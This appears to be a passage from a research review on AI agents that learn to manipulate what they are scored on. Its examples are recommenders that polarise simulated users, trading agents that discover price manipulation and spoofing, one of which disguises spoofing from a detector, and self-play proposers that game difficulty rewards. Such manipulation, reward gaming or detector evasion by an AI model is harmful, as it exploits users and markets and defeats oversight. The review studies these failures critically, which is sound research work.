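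The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it used left-wing and centrist articles to infer the user's politics during roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. By then the user had become more left-wing, and the recommender switched to showing mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on new users whose starting preferences were not in its training data. It mostly showed centrist articles to centrists, who can't be polarised in this simulation.

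Showing right-wing articles to the strong-left user can increase total clicks. If the user never changed, 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's click rate to the limit. Those eight get about 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that is *learnable*, because influencing the user would raise the expected reward, and tampering that a recommender *exploits*. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it behaves differently from how it would have behaved after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can simulate that world, but a company can't train a recommender on real people whose preferences aren't affected by its recommendations. The definition would also count a recommender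 that had learned to avoid polarising people as exploiting tampering, because its behaviour would differ too.

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about what the best policy is in their simulated world. It is weaker evidence about whether the deep-learning systems that platforms use would find that policy, which they list as something to test.

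They also compared the recommender with a simpler one that picks sources at random for the first ten articles, then sticks with whichever got the most clicks per article. The simpler one earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that the learned strategy wasn't necessary. But about a third of its random articles come from the opposing side, so it also polarises partisan users, though by accident.

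### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with researchers who class this behaviour as reward tampering. The recommender changes the user, while the rule that scores it stays the same, at one point per click. They argue that the difference matters because several fixes for reward tampering, including counterfactual agents, assume that people's true wishes have no effect on what the agent observes next. But a recommender must observe clicks to learn, and clicks depend on what people want.

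One possible fix is to model what a user likes at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. But any objective based on initial preferences would ignore an interest in politics that the user later developed independently of the recommender.

They suggest combining several models, each representing a group such as users, the people who make the content, or society at large. Every model except the one for users would plan ahead. They haven't tested this, and it may not remove the incentive to change users, because a model that plans ahead for a video maker could do well by turning viewers into devoted fans.

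### Predicting the change and penalising it

Two years before the paper that introduced Bob and Diana, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that platforms predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it.

In their simulation, a user's tastes are a direction on a circle, and users engage most with items that point the same way. Users gradually adopt more "convenient" tastes, which are better satisfied by the items they expect to see. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. All the users start with tastes around 130 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved their tastes far from there and gathered them in one region. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser extent.

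Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict such changes from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The network infers a user's current tastes and can simulate how they would develop under a different recommender. The designer can then train a new recommender on these simulated users and penalise it for changing their tastes.

The penalised objective adds three scores for each item a user picks. One is based on the user's tastes at the time (the real-time objective), another on their initial tastes (the initial objective), and the third on the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picks at random (the natural-shifts objective). The table gives average totals over a session.

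| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random picks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but users would have scored its items slightly below zero based on their initial tastes. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 and cut engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that cut slight, but a company might disagree. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum in the last column, so a high sum confirms that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that the users were better off.

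These figures come from recommenders trained and scored with full access to the simulated users' tastes. A real platform would have to rely on the predictive network, which ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly but scored them too highly. For the unpenalised one, it estimated a sum of 8.91 (the true figure was 6.33) and a score by users' initial tastes of 1.28 (the true figure was −0.08). An auditor using the network would therefore have underestimated how far that recommender had shifted users' tastes. Training on the network's simulated users still worked well. The penalised recommender trained this way had a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one.

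The method assumes that the designer knows how people's tastes translate into choices. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that it won't do so in every real setting.

### Changing users without meaning to

Many recommenders are designed as if users' tastes never change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses mathematically what happens when such a recommender serves people whose tastes move towards whatever it shows them. The recommender estimates each user's tastes from their ratings and favours items that seem to match. A number, a, sets how strongly it favours them. At a = 0 it picks at random, and at very high values it nearly always picks the apparent best match.

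Suppose there are only two articles, one at −1 on a political scale and one at 1, and a user's taste is a number y between them. Once the recommender has estimated y correctly, the average position of the articles it shows is tanh(ay), a function that rises steeply near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The user's taste keeps moving until it matches what the recommender shows on average:

y = tanh(ay)

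If a is 0.5, the only solution is 0, and everyone ends up in the centre. If a is 2, there are also solutions near −0.96 and 0.96, and someone who starts slightly right of centre will tend to drift to 0.96. The extra solutions appear once a passes 1. In Lankireddy and colleagues' three-item example, all the users they plotted ended up with the same tastes at a = 7 but different tastes at a = 8.

The recommender wrongly assumes that the user's tastes are fixed, but its estimates still end up matching them because the tastes eventually settle. A platform therefore can't conclude from accurate predictions that its recommender hasn't changed users' tastes. This recommender isn't rewarded for changing users, so methods that remove incentives to change them wouldn't help.

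The model also casts doubt on Carroll and colleagues' use of a random recommender to represent no influence. In the model, random recommendations move every user to the same average taste, which is a large change for anyone who started with a different one.

When a recommender serves several users, it can also make one user's tastes resemble another's. In one simulation, the recommender had almost identical descriptions of two users, one of whom made only 2 per cent of the visits. It had too little data to distinguish them, and the rare visitor ended up with tastes like the frequent visitor's. When both visited often, it learned the difference and their tastes diverged. In a simulation of 100 users, about 70 came to favour the same item. When Lankireddy and colleagues changed how the recommender described users, in a way that helps it learn their tastes correctly, all 100 did.

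### The rule for how people change

Krueger and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that the training method made the difference, because the simulated users followed the same rules with and without copying. It can't show that real platforms offer the same incentive, because the researchers wrote those rules, and different rules favour different strategies. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, for example, people come to like whatever they see. Showing left-wing users right-wing articles there would make them like those articles more, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's three-phase strategy would backfire.

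The rule matters just as much when designers openly want to influence people. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) studies a recommender designed to increase the share of people who prefer item 1 to item 2. If a user likes the item shown, the population shifts towards that item, and if the user dislikes it, the population shifts towards the other one. Suppose people who prefer item 1 like it only 50 per cent of the time and like item 2 30 per cent of the time. Showing them item 1 shifts the population towards item 1 with probability 0.5, but showing them item 2 does so with probability 0.7, because they will probably dislike it. The best policy is therefore to show them item 2, so someone checking whether the recommender promotes item 1 would see it recommending item 2 instead.

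Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, followed up Kasirzadeh and Evans's work by giving recommenders rewards meant to polarise or depolarise simulated users. Sparr presents the work as a warning about what designers might do as user modelling improves, and doesn't claim that they are doing it now.

Most of these models also leave out people's ability to resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses a user who clicks on recommendations less and less. In the long run, this user's opinions drift less than if they had kept clicking at the same rate. But the user eventually stops clicking and gets nothing more from the content.

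### Language models as users

Researchers can avoid writing an equation for how people change by having language models play the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games this way. For each shopper, a language model wrote a first-person profile based on a real customer's purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, the shoppers each picked one item from a list of recommendations and gave a reason, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on these choices. Every few rounds, the language model reviewed each shopper's history and updated the profile.

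Yang and colleagues compared two older recommenders, which score items individually, with two *generative* ones, which produce a recommendation as a sequence of codes, much as a language model produces words. The generative recommenders generally kept showing each shopper a wider range of products, and recommendations for different shoppers grew similar more slowly. But the codes they generated could still become less varied over the rounds, especially when the codes were based on what people buy together rather than on what the products are. Larger models kept more variety and were less likely to lose track of niche products.

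The study mainly measures how the recommendations narrow, rather than whether the recommenders learned to narrow people's tastes because doing so was rewarded. The researchers still shaped how the shoppers could change. Their instructions specify when the language model should revise a profile and what it should consider, and the original profile always remains as an anchor. Shoppers must choose something from every list, so they can't get bored and leave, unlike users of Krueger and colleagues' site.

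Other researchers use simulated users to train recommenders as well as to study them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a learned model of how people engage with items. To check that the model responds to a person's history, the researchers changed some past five-star ratings to one star, and its predictions changed accordingly. They describe the model as a useful stand-in for rewards and "not an oracle". A recommender trained on a model that responds to history could also learn which histories are worth creating. If the model overestimates how easily people change, the recommender could learn to manipulate simulated users in ways that would only annoy real ones.

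## Simulated markets where trading agents move the price they profit from

A trading agent can profit from a price that its own orders have moved. Suppose a share trades at 100 and each purchase of 100 shares raises the price by 1. The agent buys 100 shares at 100 and another 100 at 101, which lifts the price to 102. It then sells all 200 at 102. It has spent 20,100 and received 20,400, so it gains 300 before costs, although nothing about the company has changed.

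A series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings is a *round trip*. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) defines price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit after costs. Other economists call this a *dynamic arbitrage*. The trader doesn't need to know anything about the company, only how prices respond to orders. If the agent in the example had not traded, the price would have stayed at 100, so the whole gain of 300 is manufactured.

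### Why small purchases and one large sale can pay

The gain of 300 assumes that each order trades at the price just before it arrived. In practice, a large order uses up the best offers, so its average price includes part of the price change it causes. If each order instead trades halfway between the prices before and after it, the two purchases cost 100.5 and 101.5 a share, or 20,200 in total. If selling the 200 shares then lowers the price by 2, back to 100, the sale averages 101 a share and also brings in 20,200, so the gain is zero.

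The agent can still profit if an order's effect on the price grows less than in proportion to its size, which economists call *concave* impact. For example, if impact grows with the square root of size and 100 shares move the price by 1, two purchases of 100 shares raise the price by 2, but one sale of 200 lowers it by only 1.41. The sale then averages about 101.29 a share and brings in 20,259, for a gain of 59. An extra cost of 0.15 a share on the 400 shares traded would wipe out the gain.

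Huberman and Stanzl separate an order's *temporary* impact, which affects only that order's price, from its *permanent* impact, which carries over to later prices. They proved that if permanent impact follows the same rule at all times, it must be proportional to order size. Otherwise a trader can find round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, even relative to the risk. Earlier studies had measured impact that wasn't proportional, which would imply that people could manipulate real markets. But those studies may have confused temporary effects with permanent ones or wrongly assumed that the rule never changes.

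Concave impact doesn't always allow manipulation. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) notes that researchers usually find concave impact for large orders, and aims to reproduce it without dynamic arbitrage. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) does this with a price that responds in proportion to net order flow. Impact is concave in this model because other traders counteract the price movement.

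According to *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014), any viable model should rule out profitable round trips by traders with no information about future prices. If so, an agent that finds such a round trip in a simulation may be exploiting a flaw in the simulator rather than a weakness in real markets.

### A learner with no model of the market

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a market that allows profitable round trips and tested whether a learning agent would find them. Each session has 21 steps. At each step the agent can buy or sell up to 15 shares, and it must finish the session with none. An order's permanent impact on the price grows with its size to the power 0.1, so an order for ten shares moves the price only 1.26 times as far as an order for one. The agent also pays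 a temporary cost that grows with the square of the order's size.

The learner used deep reinforcement learning. It observed the time, the price and its own holdings, but had no description of how orders moved the price. Early in training, it mixed purchases and sales. By the end of 500 practice sessions, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything at the last step.

The expected gain from this pattern is easy to work out. If the agent buys v shares at each of the 20 steps and then sells them all, it gains on average

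0.021 × v^1.1 − 0.126 × v²

The first term is the profit from moving the price, and the second is the cost of trading. The agent loses 0.105 when it trades one share a step. It earns the most, 0.0005, when it trades about 0.07 of a share a step.

Tsaknaki and colleagues ran 1,000 tests at each of three levels of volatility, the size of the price's random movements. They compared the learner with two strategies calculated from the true model of the market. One could use only a single buying speed and a single selling speed, while the other could vary its speed freely. Two other strategies used the correct form of the model but estimated its parameters from 500 or 5,000 sample orders.

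The table gives average gains in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. For the rivals that relied on estimates, the researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times, and the number in brackets is how many of those repetitions gave an average significantly different from zero.

| Strategy | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
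|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, 500 sessions | 5 (p = 0.001) | 5 (p = 0.01) | 11 (p = 0.40) |
| True model, two speeds | 13 (p = 0.01) | 14 (p = 0.07) | 32 (p = 0.48) |
| True model, any speeds | 23 (p = 0.02) | 25 (p = 0.11) | 48 (p = 0.58) |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 (54 of 100) | −2,562 (34 of 100) | −5,942 (46 of 100) |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 (36 of 100) | 1 (5 of 100) | −4,082 (33 of 100) |

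At the two lower levels, the learner's average gain of 0.0005 was small but statistically significant, and about the most its trading pattern can earn. The strategies based on the true model earned more on average, but their results varied much more from run to run, so some have weaker p-values.

The learner's main advantage was needing little data. With 500 sample orders, the model-based rival lost money at every volatility level, probably because it sometimes underestimated trading costs and traded far too much. With 5,000, the rival roughly broke even at volatility 0.003, and its 5 significant results in 100 were about what chance would produce. At 0.002 it earned more than the learner, but used ten times as much data.

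No strategy made a significant gain at volatility 0.0168, the level that Tsaknaki and colleagues based on real movements in Microsoft's share price. Their impact rule is also more sharply curved than the square-root rule that researchers often use. By their formula, changing only the exponent, from 0.1 to 0.5, would cut the best two-speed gain by about 95 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can profit from moving prices in a favourable market, but gives little evidence of how much it could earn in a real one.

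### What the learner was rewarded for

The paper's reward formula makes it less clear what the learner discovered. At each step, the reward is

r = S × v − κ × v²

where S is the price, v is the number of shares bought (negative for a sale) and κ (kappa) sets the trading cost. Buying one share at 100 therefore adds about 100 to the reward, although the agent has spent that money. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this formula favours buying at each step. When they reversed the sign of the first term, so that sales earned reward instead, the learner's early trades switched from buying to selling.

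An agent in this market can profit by pushing the price up and then selling, or by pushing it down and then buying back at the lower price. It must finish with no shares, so it has to reverse whichever trade it makes first. The learner may therefore have learned only which kind of trade the formula rewarded, and not that its early purchases raised the price of its final sale.

That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that cared only about the present step would buy the maximum of 15 shares at any ordinary price, yet the learner's trades became smaller during training. The forced sale at the end may explain this, since the formula counts a sale against the agent. A useful check would be to train the same learner in a market with proportional impact, where the same pattern loses money at these trading costs. If it still bought for 20 steps and then sold, it wouldn't be learning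 to manipulate the price.

Tsaknaki and colleagues argue only that a learner can find manipulation where the market already allows it. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present by design, and the experiment tested whether this training would lead the learner to pursue it.

### When the designer supplies the manipulation

Other studies concern *spoofing*, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. Exchanges publish an *order book*, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices that no one has yet accepted. A large offer to buy suggests that the price will rise, so other traders may start buying. The spoofer can then sell to them and cancel the offer.

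*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader's progress towards a profit target as moves on a small grid. A blocked square represents a contract that too few people are trading. The trader can buy or sell either honestly or manipulatively, and the manipulative actions can move the blocked square out of the way. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, manipulation was among the best choices from most squares. From one square, the trader could reach the target in two manipulative moves instead of four honest ones.

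Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then imposed fines by raising the cost of every manipulative action to as much as 4.53, compared with 1 for an ordinary trade, and only honest actions remained optimal. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well, because some manipulative actions were still optimal with only a 10 per cent chance of shifting the blocked square.

This shows when an agent would choose manipulation if given it as an option, but not whether the agent would come up with it on its own. The researchers also say they chose grids on which manipulation could be optimal, because on others it might never be. The fines work because every manipulative action is labeled as manipulative, which real orders aren't.

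### A pump-and-dump that emerged from buying and selling

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) let an agent buy one share, sell one or do nothing at regular intervals, without giving it any trading strategies. Each candidate strategy was a list of 800 such choices. A *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection, tried 10,000 lists in a simulated market. It kept the 400 most profitable, made new lists by splicing and randomly altering them, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

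The market had 900 other traders, who responded to the share's underlying value, recent price trends and random noise. The winning list bought heavily at the start and pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then bought because the price was rising, so it kept climbing after the agent slowed its purchases. The agent sold its shares at the higher prices. This strategy is called a *pump-and-dump*.

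Mizuta also ran the search as a *backtest*, which scores trades against a fixed record of prices, so the agent's orders had no effect on the price. The winning list then mostly bought shares when they were below their underlying value. A backtest scores the agent as if it had no influence on prices, just as a path-specific objective scores it as if it had no influence on users' tastes. It therefore doesn't reward a pump-and-dump, but it also can't teach an agent to break up a large order to avoid driving the price against itself.

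Comparing a trade's actual profit with its profit in a backtest can help identify manufactured gains. Someone who buys an underpriced share earns less than in the backtest because their own buying raises the price they pay, while someone who runs a pump-and-dump earns more. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues similarly say that most honest traders treat their effect on the price as a cost, while a spoofer profits from it. This comparison is easy in a simulator, but in a real market nobody can observe what prices would have been without the trades.

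Mizuta ran the full search only once, and the other traders used the same random numbers in every simulation. The winning list was therefore fitted to one market history and isn't a rule that would work in another. Mizuta argues that a single success is enough to show that an agent can discover manipulation without its builder intending it. A single success can't show how easily this happens, though, and the market was favourable to manipulation because the other traders' formula gave recent trends, on average, 100 times as much weight as underlying value.

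### Spoofing as a sequence of ordinary orders

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, analyses a case between these two. The agent is a *market maker*, which offers both to buy and to sell and earns the *spread*, the gap between the two prices. Its objective penalises holding or owing a large number of shares. At each step it can place a small or large order in the book, trade immediately or do nothing, and it cancels any unfilled orders before the next step.

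Placing a large buy order and then a sell order is spoofing, though neither action is on its own. This could be profitable because a seller benefits when the order book looks full of buyers. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had about a 13 per cent chance of going through within a second when the book was balanced, and 19 per cent when buy orders dominated.

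Cartea and colleagues worked out the market maker's best policy instead of training a particular learner. For every stock they examined, the policy included spoofing if the market maker's aversion to holding shares fell within a certain range. The market maker spoofed more often when it was less averse to holding shares, and was less likely to spoof when the spread was narrow. It spoofed only if it valued future rewards, because the large spoof order helps only at the next step. With two market makers, the algorithms could learn to take advantage of each other's spoofing.

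Sometimes the agent would benefit from having its large order filled, because it could then quickly resell the shares to traders whom the order had misled. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), which presents a later version of the model, calls all of this *quote-based manipulation* and uses *spoofing* only for orders that benefit the agent more if nobody accepts them.

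Cartea and colleagues stress that they didn't give the agent an action that spoofs, but they did give it a means of misleading other traders and left it to work out the sequence. In their model, large and small orders have the same chance of being filled and the same immediate payoff, and at most one unit of a large order can trade. A large order differs only in that it tilts the order book. The main model also assumes that a large order always tilts the book and that traders respond as they would to a genuine imbalance.

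### Training with a spoofing detector

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tried to stop a learner from spoofing by penalising orders that resembled spoofing. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program that bought shares, placed large buy orders just below the best price, waited for others to bid the price up, and then sold its shares and cancelled the orders.

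Byrd used this program to train a detector. It scores a trader's last 20 actions from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the sequence looks more like spoofing. The training data came from about 2.6 million sequences, of which 3.2 per cent were from the spoofing program. On sequences set aside for testing, the detector raised 36 false alarms and missed one case. Its only information about each action was whether it placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell.

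Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a learning agent rewarded for profit minus a small transaction cost. Trained without the detector, the agent learned to spoof. Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to prevent this.

*Reward shaping* multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by 1 minus the detector's output. If a sale earns 10,000 and the detector gives 0.9, the learner receives only 1,000. *Action reranking* adjusts the estimated value of each possible action before the learner chooses one. It adds the action to the recent history, runs the detector on the result, and multiplies the estimate by the same factor. This can backfire when the estimate is negative. If the detector gives 0.9, an estimate of −2 becomes −0.2, so the suspicious action looks better than before.

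The table shows average daily results in dollars. The last column gives the average for the fast traders who relied on the order book.

| Agent | Detector's average output | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Learner that can only trade immediately or wait | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
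| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Both methods sharply reduced the behaviour that the detector recognised and cut the order-book traders' losses by almost 90 per cent. The learner kept about a third of its profit. Byrd concludes that it remained profitable without learning to spoof.

That conclusion depends on treating the detector's output as the definition of spoofing, as Byrd says. The guided learners still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rules, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much to them. Some of the extra profit may be legitimate, since neither honest agent in the table placed orders that waited in the book, and such orders can earn money without misleading anyone. But the size of the losses suggests that the guided learners were still misleading the traders who watched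 the book. The averages could also hide occasional blatant spoofing, since an average of 0.072 could mean that every sequence looked slightly suspicious or that about 7 per cent were obvious.

Rerunning the simulation with traders who ignore the learner's unfilled orders would help to show where its profit came from. If the profit disappeared, it had come from misleading other traders; otherwise, it had another source.

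Reward shaping that penalises detected spoofing still gives an agent the full reward for profits from manipulation that the detector misses. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a study in which a model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. Byrd acknowledges that the penalty can inhibit only what the detector recognises, and recommends combining several detectors. This would cover more kinds of manipulation, but each detector would still need labelled examples.

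Limiting what the agent can do avoids the need for a detector. Byrd's learner that could only trade immediately or wait couldn't spoof, because it had no way to place an order and then cancel it. But market makers need to place and cancel orders to offer prices to other traders. The restriction also wouldn't have stopped Mizuta's pump-and-dump, which required only buying and selling.

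## Training experiments in which models set their own tasks

In some training methods, the model is supposed to create its own opportunities for reward. A language model writes practice problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results, so people don't have to write the problems. A cleaning robot could practise in the same way by tipping over bins and cleaning up the mess. That would be worthwhile only if the robot got better at cleaning up real messes, rather than just at tipping bins. The main difficulty with these methods is telling which made-up tasks are worth solving.

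### How a model sets itself a task

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on short computer programs that the models wrote themselves. One model plays two roles. As the *proposer* it sets tasks, and as the *solver* it tries to solve them. A typical round has five steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program, along with an input for it.
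2. A computer runs the program, and the output becomes the marked answer. The computer rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a banned software package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output several times, without running the program.
4. The solver earns a point for each correct prediction. The proposer's reward depends on the *solve rate*, p, which is the fraction of correct attempts.
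5. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the most in each role.

In other rounds, the solver has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one program, which returns its input unchanged. Training raised a coding model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent on a set of outside tests. The previous best model of that size, trained on human-written problems, scored 1.8 points lower. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 13.2 with fourteen billion. The seven-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although it had practised only on programs.

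### Why tasks should be neither trivial nor impossible

The proposer could exploit a reward for the solver's success by setting trivial tasks, such as predicting the output of a program that prints "1", and a reward for the solver's failure by setting impossible ones.

Tasks that the solver almost always or almost never completes teach it little. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the solver learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of identical scores as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, this probability is under 1 per cent when p is 0.5, but 66 per cent when p is 0.05.

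A common solution is to pay the proposer most for tasks of medium difficulty:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 at p = 0, rises to 1 at p = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at p = 1. Zhao and colleagues used a different formula, in which the reward is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds and 1 − p otherwise.

| Solve rate | Paying for success | Paying for failure | Medium difficulty | Absolute Zero |
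|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer's reward may matter less than this suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the average score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with another model. Training the proposer for difficulty raised coding accuracy from 55.0 to 56.9 per cent but barely changed mathematics accuracy, which went from 48.0 to 47.7 per cent.

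### Coin flips and the noisy television

A task can have a medium solve rate and still be useless. Suppose the proposer writes a program that tosses a coin, and the answer marked correct is "heads". A solver that guesses is right half the time, so p is 0.5 and the proposer earns the full reward of 1. The solver learns nothing, because training pushes it towards "heads" on this task and towards "tails" on the next.

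The formula used in Absolute Zero has the same gap, but it favours tasks with a lower chance of success. If the solver has eight attempts and can only guess at random, a task with two possible answers earns the proposer about 0.50 on average, and one with four earns about 0.65.

Researchers had already encountered this problem in curiosity-driven agents, which earn reward for seeing things they failed to predict. This reward usually encourages exploration, but an agent that finds a television showing random static may watch it forever, because it never gets better at predicting the next picture. This is called the *noisy television* problem. One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, so static earns nothing. A proposer has more freedom than a curious agent because it can make its own source of noise.

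Running each program twice is only a partial defence. A coin-tossing program that got past the list of banned packages would give the same output twice half the time. With ten runs, it would pass only once in 512 times. But extra runs detect only randomness. A program could scramble a long number with hundreds of steps of arithmetic and print whether the middle digit is odd. Its output would be the same every time, but a solver that can't do that much arithmetic unaided would still have to guess.

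### What happens without a validity check

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such checks matter. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of its own programs, and gave the proposer a reward of 1 − p. In some runs, a *gate* admitted a task only if the program worked and gave the same output twice. In others, it admitted anything the computer could read as a task.

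Before training, the model predicted outputs correctly about 14 per cent of the time. Training with the gate raised its accuracy to between 67 and 71 per cent, while training without the gate lowered it to below 1 per cent whichever rewards the researchers used.

Two kinds of failure caused the collapse. In some runs, the solver earned reward for matching the program's real output. The proposer then wrote programs whose output depended on things like Python's internal randomisation or how the computer displays decimals, so the marked answers became useless for training. In other runs, the solver earned reward when its attempts agreed with one another. It learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and within about 200 steps it earned nearly the full reward while giving almost no correct answers.

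Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every valid program has exactly one output. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse without the gate. Those rewarded for matching the real output stayed close to their starting accuracy of 53 per cent without the gate and reached about 61 per cent with it.

In runs that rewarded agreement, letting through 5 per cent of the invalid tasks sharply widened the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training, but barely changed its test accuracy. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when 20 per cent of the invalid tasks got through, but was only 0.4 per cent when 40 per cent did. A developer who watched only the test scores might therefore not have noticed the problem until the model was close to collapse.

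The gate couldn't sustain the supply of useful tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the training pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the older tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside.

### Answers chosen by vote

Most questions can't be answered by running a program. R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains a proposer and a solver on reasoning questions and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This works only while that answer is usually right.

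According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of the answers R-Zero marked as correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent during training. At 63 per cent, more than a third of these answers are wrong, and the solver earns reward for repeating them. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, accuracy fell from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds as the proposer got stronger.

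Rewarding medium difficulty makes this worse. If the computer measures difficulty by how often the solver's attempts match their majority answer, the proposer gets the most reward when only half of them match. On those questions, the majority answer is weak evidence of the right answer.

This may be one reason why gains from self-training can run out. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), models trained on answers they had marked themselves. By the third round, a small mathematics model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 per cent and a larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. However, *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images they generate themselves, reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round.

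*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the proposer a few human-written examples. It then trains the solver on medium-difficulty tasks from both the proposer and people.

### Breaking code in order to repair it

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to put bugs into real software and then fix them. The model closely resembles the robot that tips over bins, except that it damages only an isolated copy of the software.

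As the proposer, the model explores the code, works out how to run its tests, and introduces a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver receives the broken code and the missing tests, which specify what the repaired code must do.

The proposer could easily write worthless bugs, so the computer checks each one. The tests must come from files that were already in the software, because a model that writes tests for its own code can write easy ones. The bug must make some previously passing tests fail. The computer also undoes the changes to one file at a time and rejects the bug unless each reversal fixes at least one test. This stops the proposer from adding irrelevant changes to make a bug look complicated.

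The proposer loses 1 point for an invalid bug and 0.8 points for a bug that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise, its reward is 1 − 1.8p, where p is the fraction of attempts in which the solver fixes the bug. The proposer therefore earns 0.82 points for a bug that the solver fixes one time in ten, but only 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time.

The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It did better throughout training than a model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, which the training tasks did not, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of task.

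The reward alone didn't produce useful bugs. When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the proposer made superficial one-line changes that taught the solver little. They got better results by telling the proposer to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements. They also turned the solver's failed repairs into new tasks, which gave the solver more natural mistakes to fix.

### Fabricated difficulty

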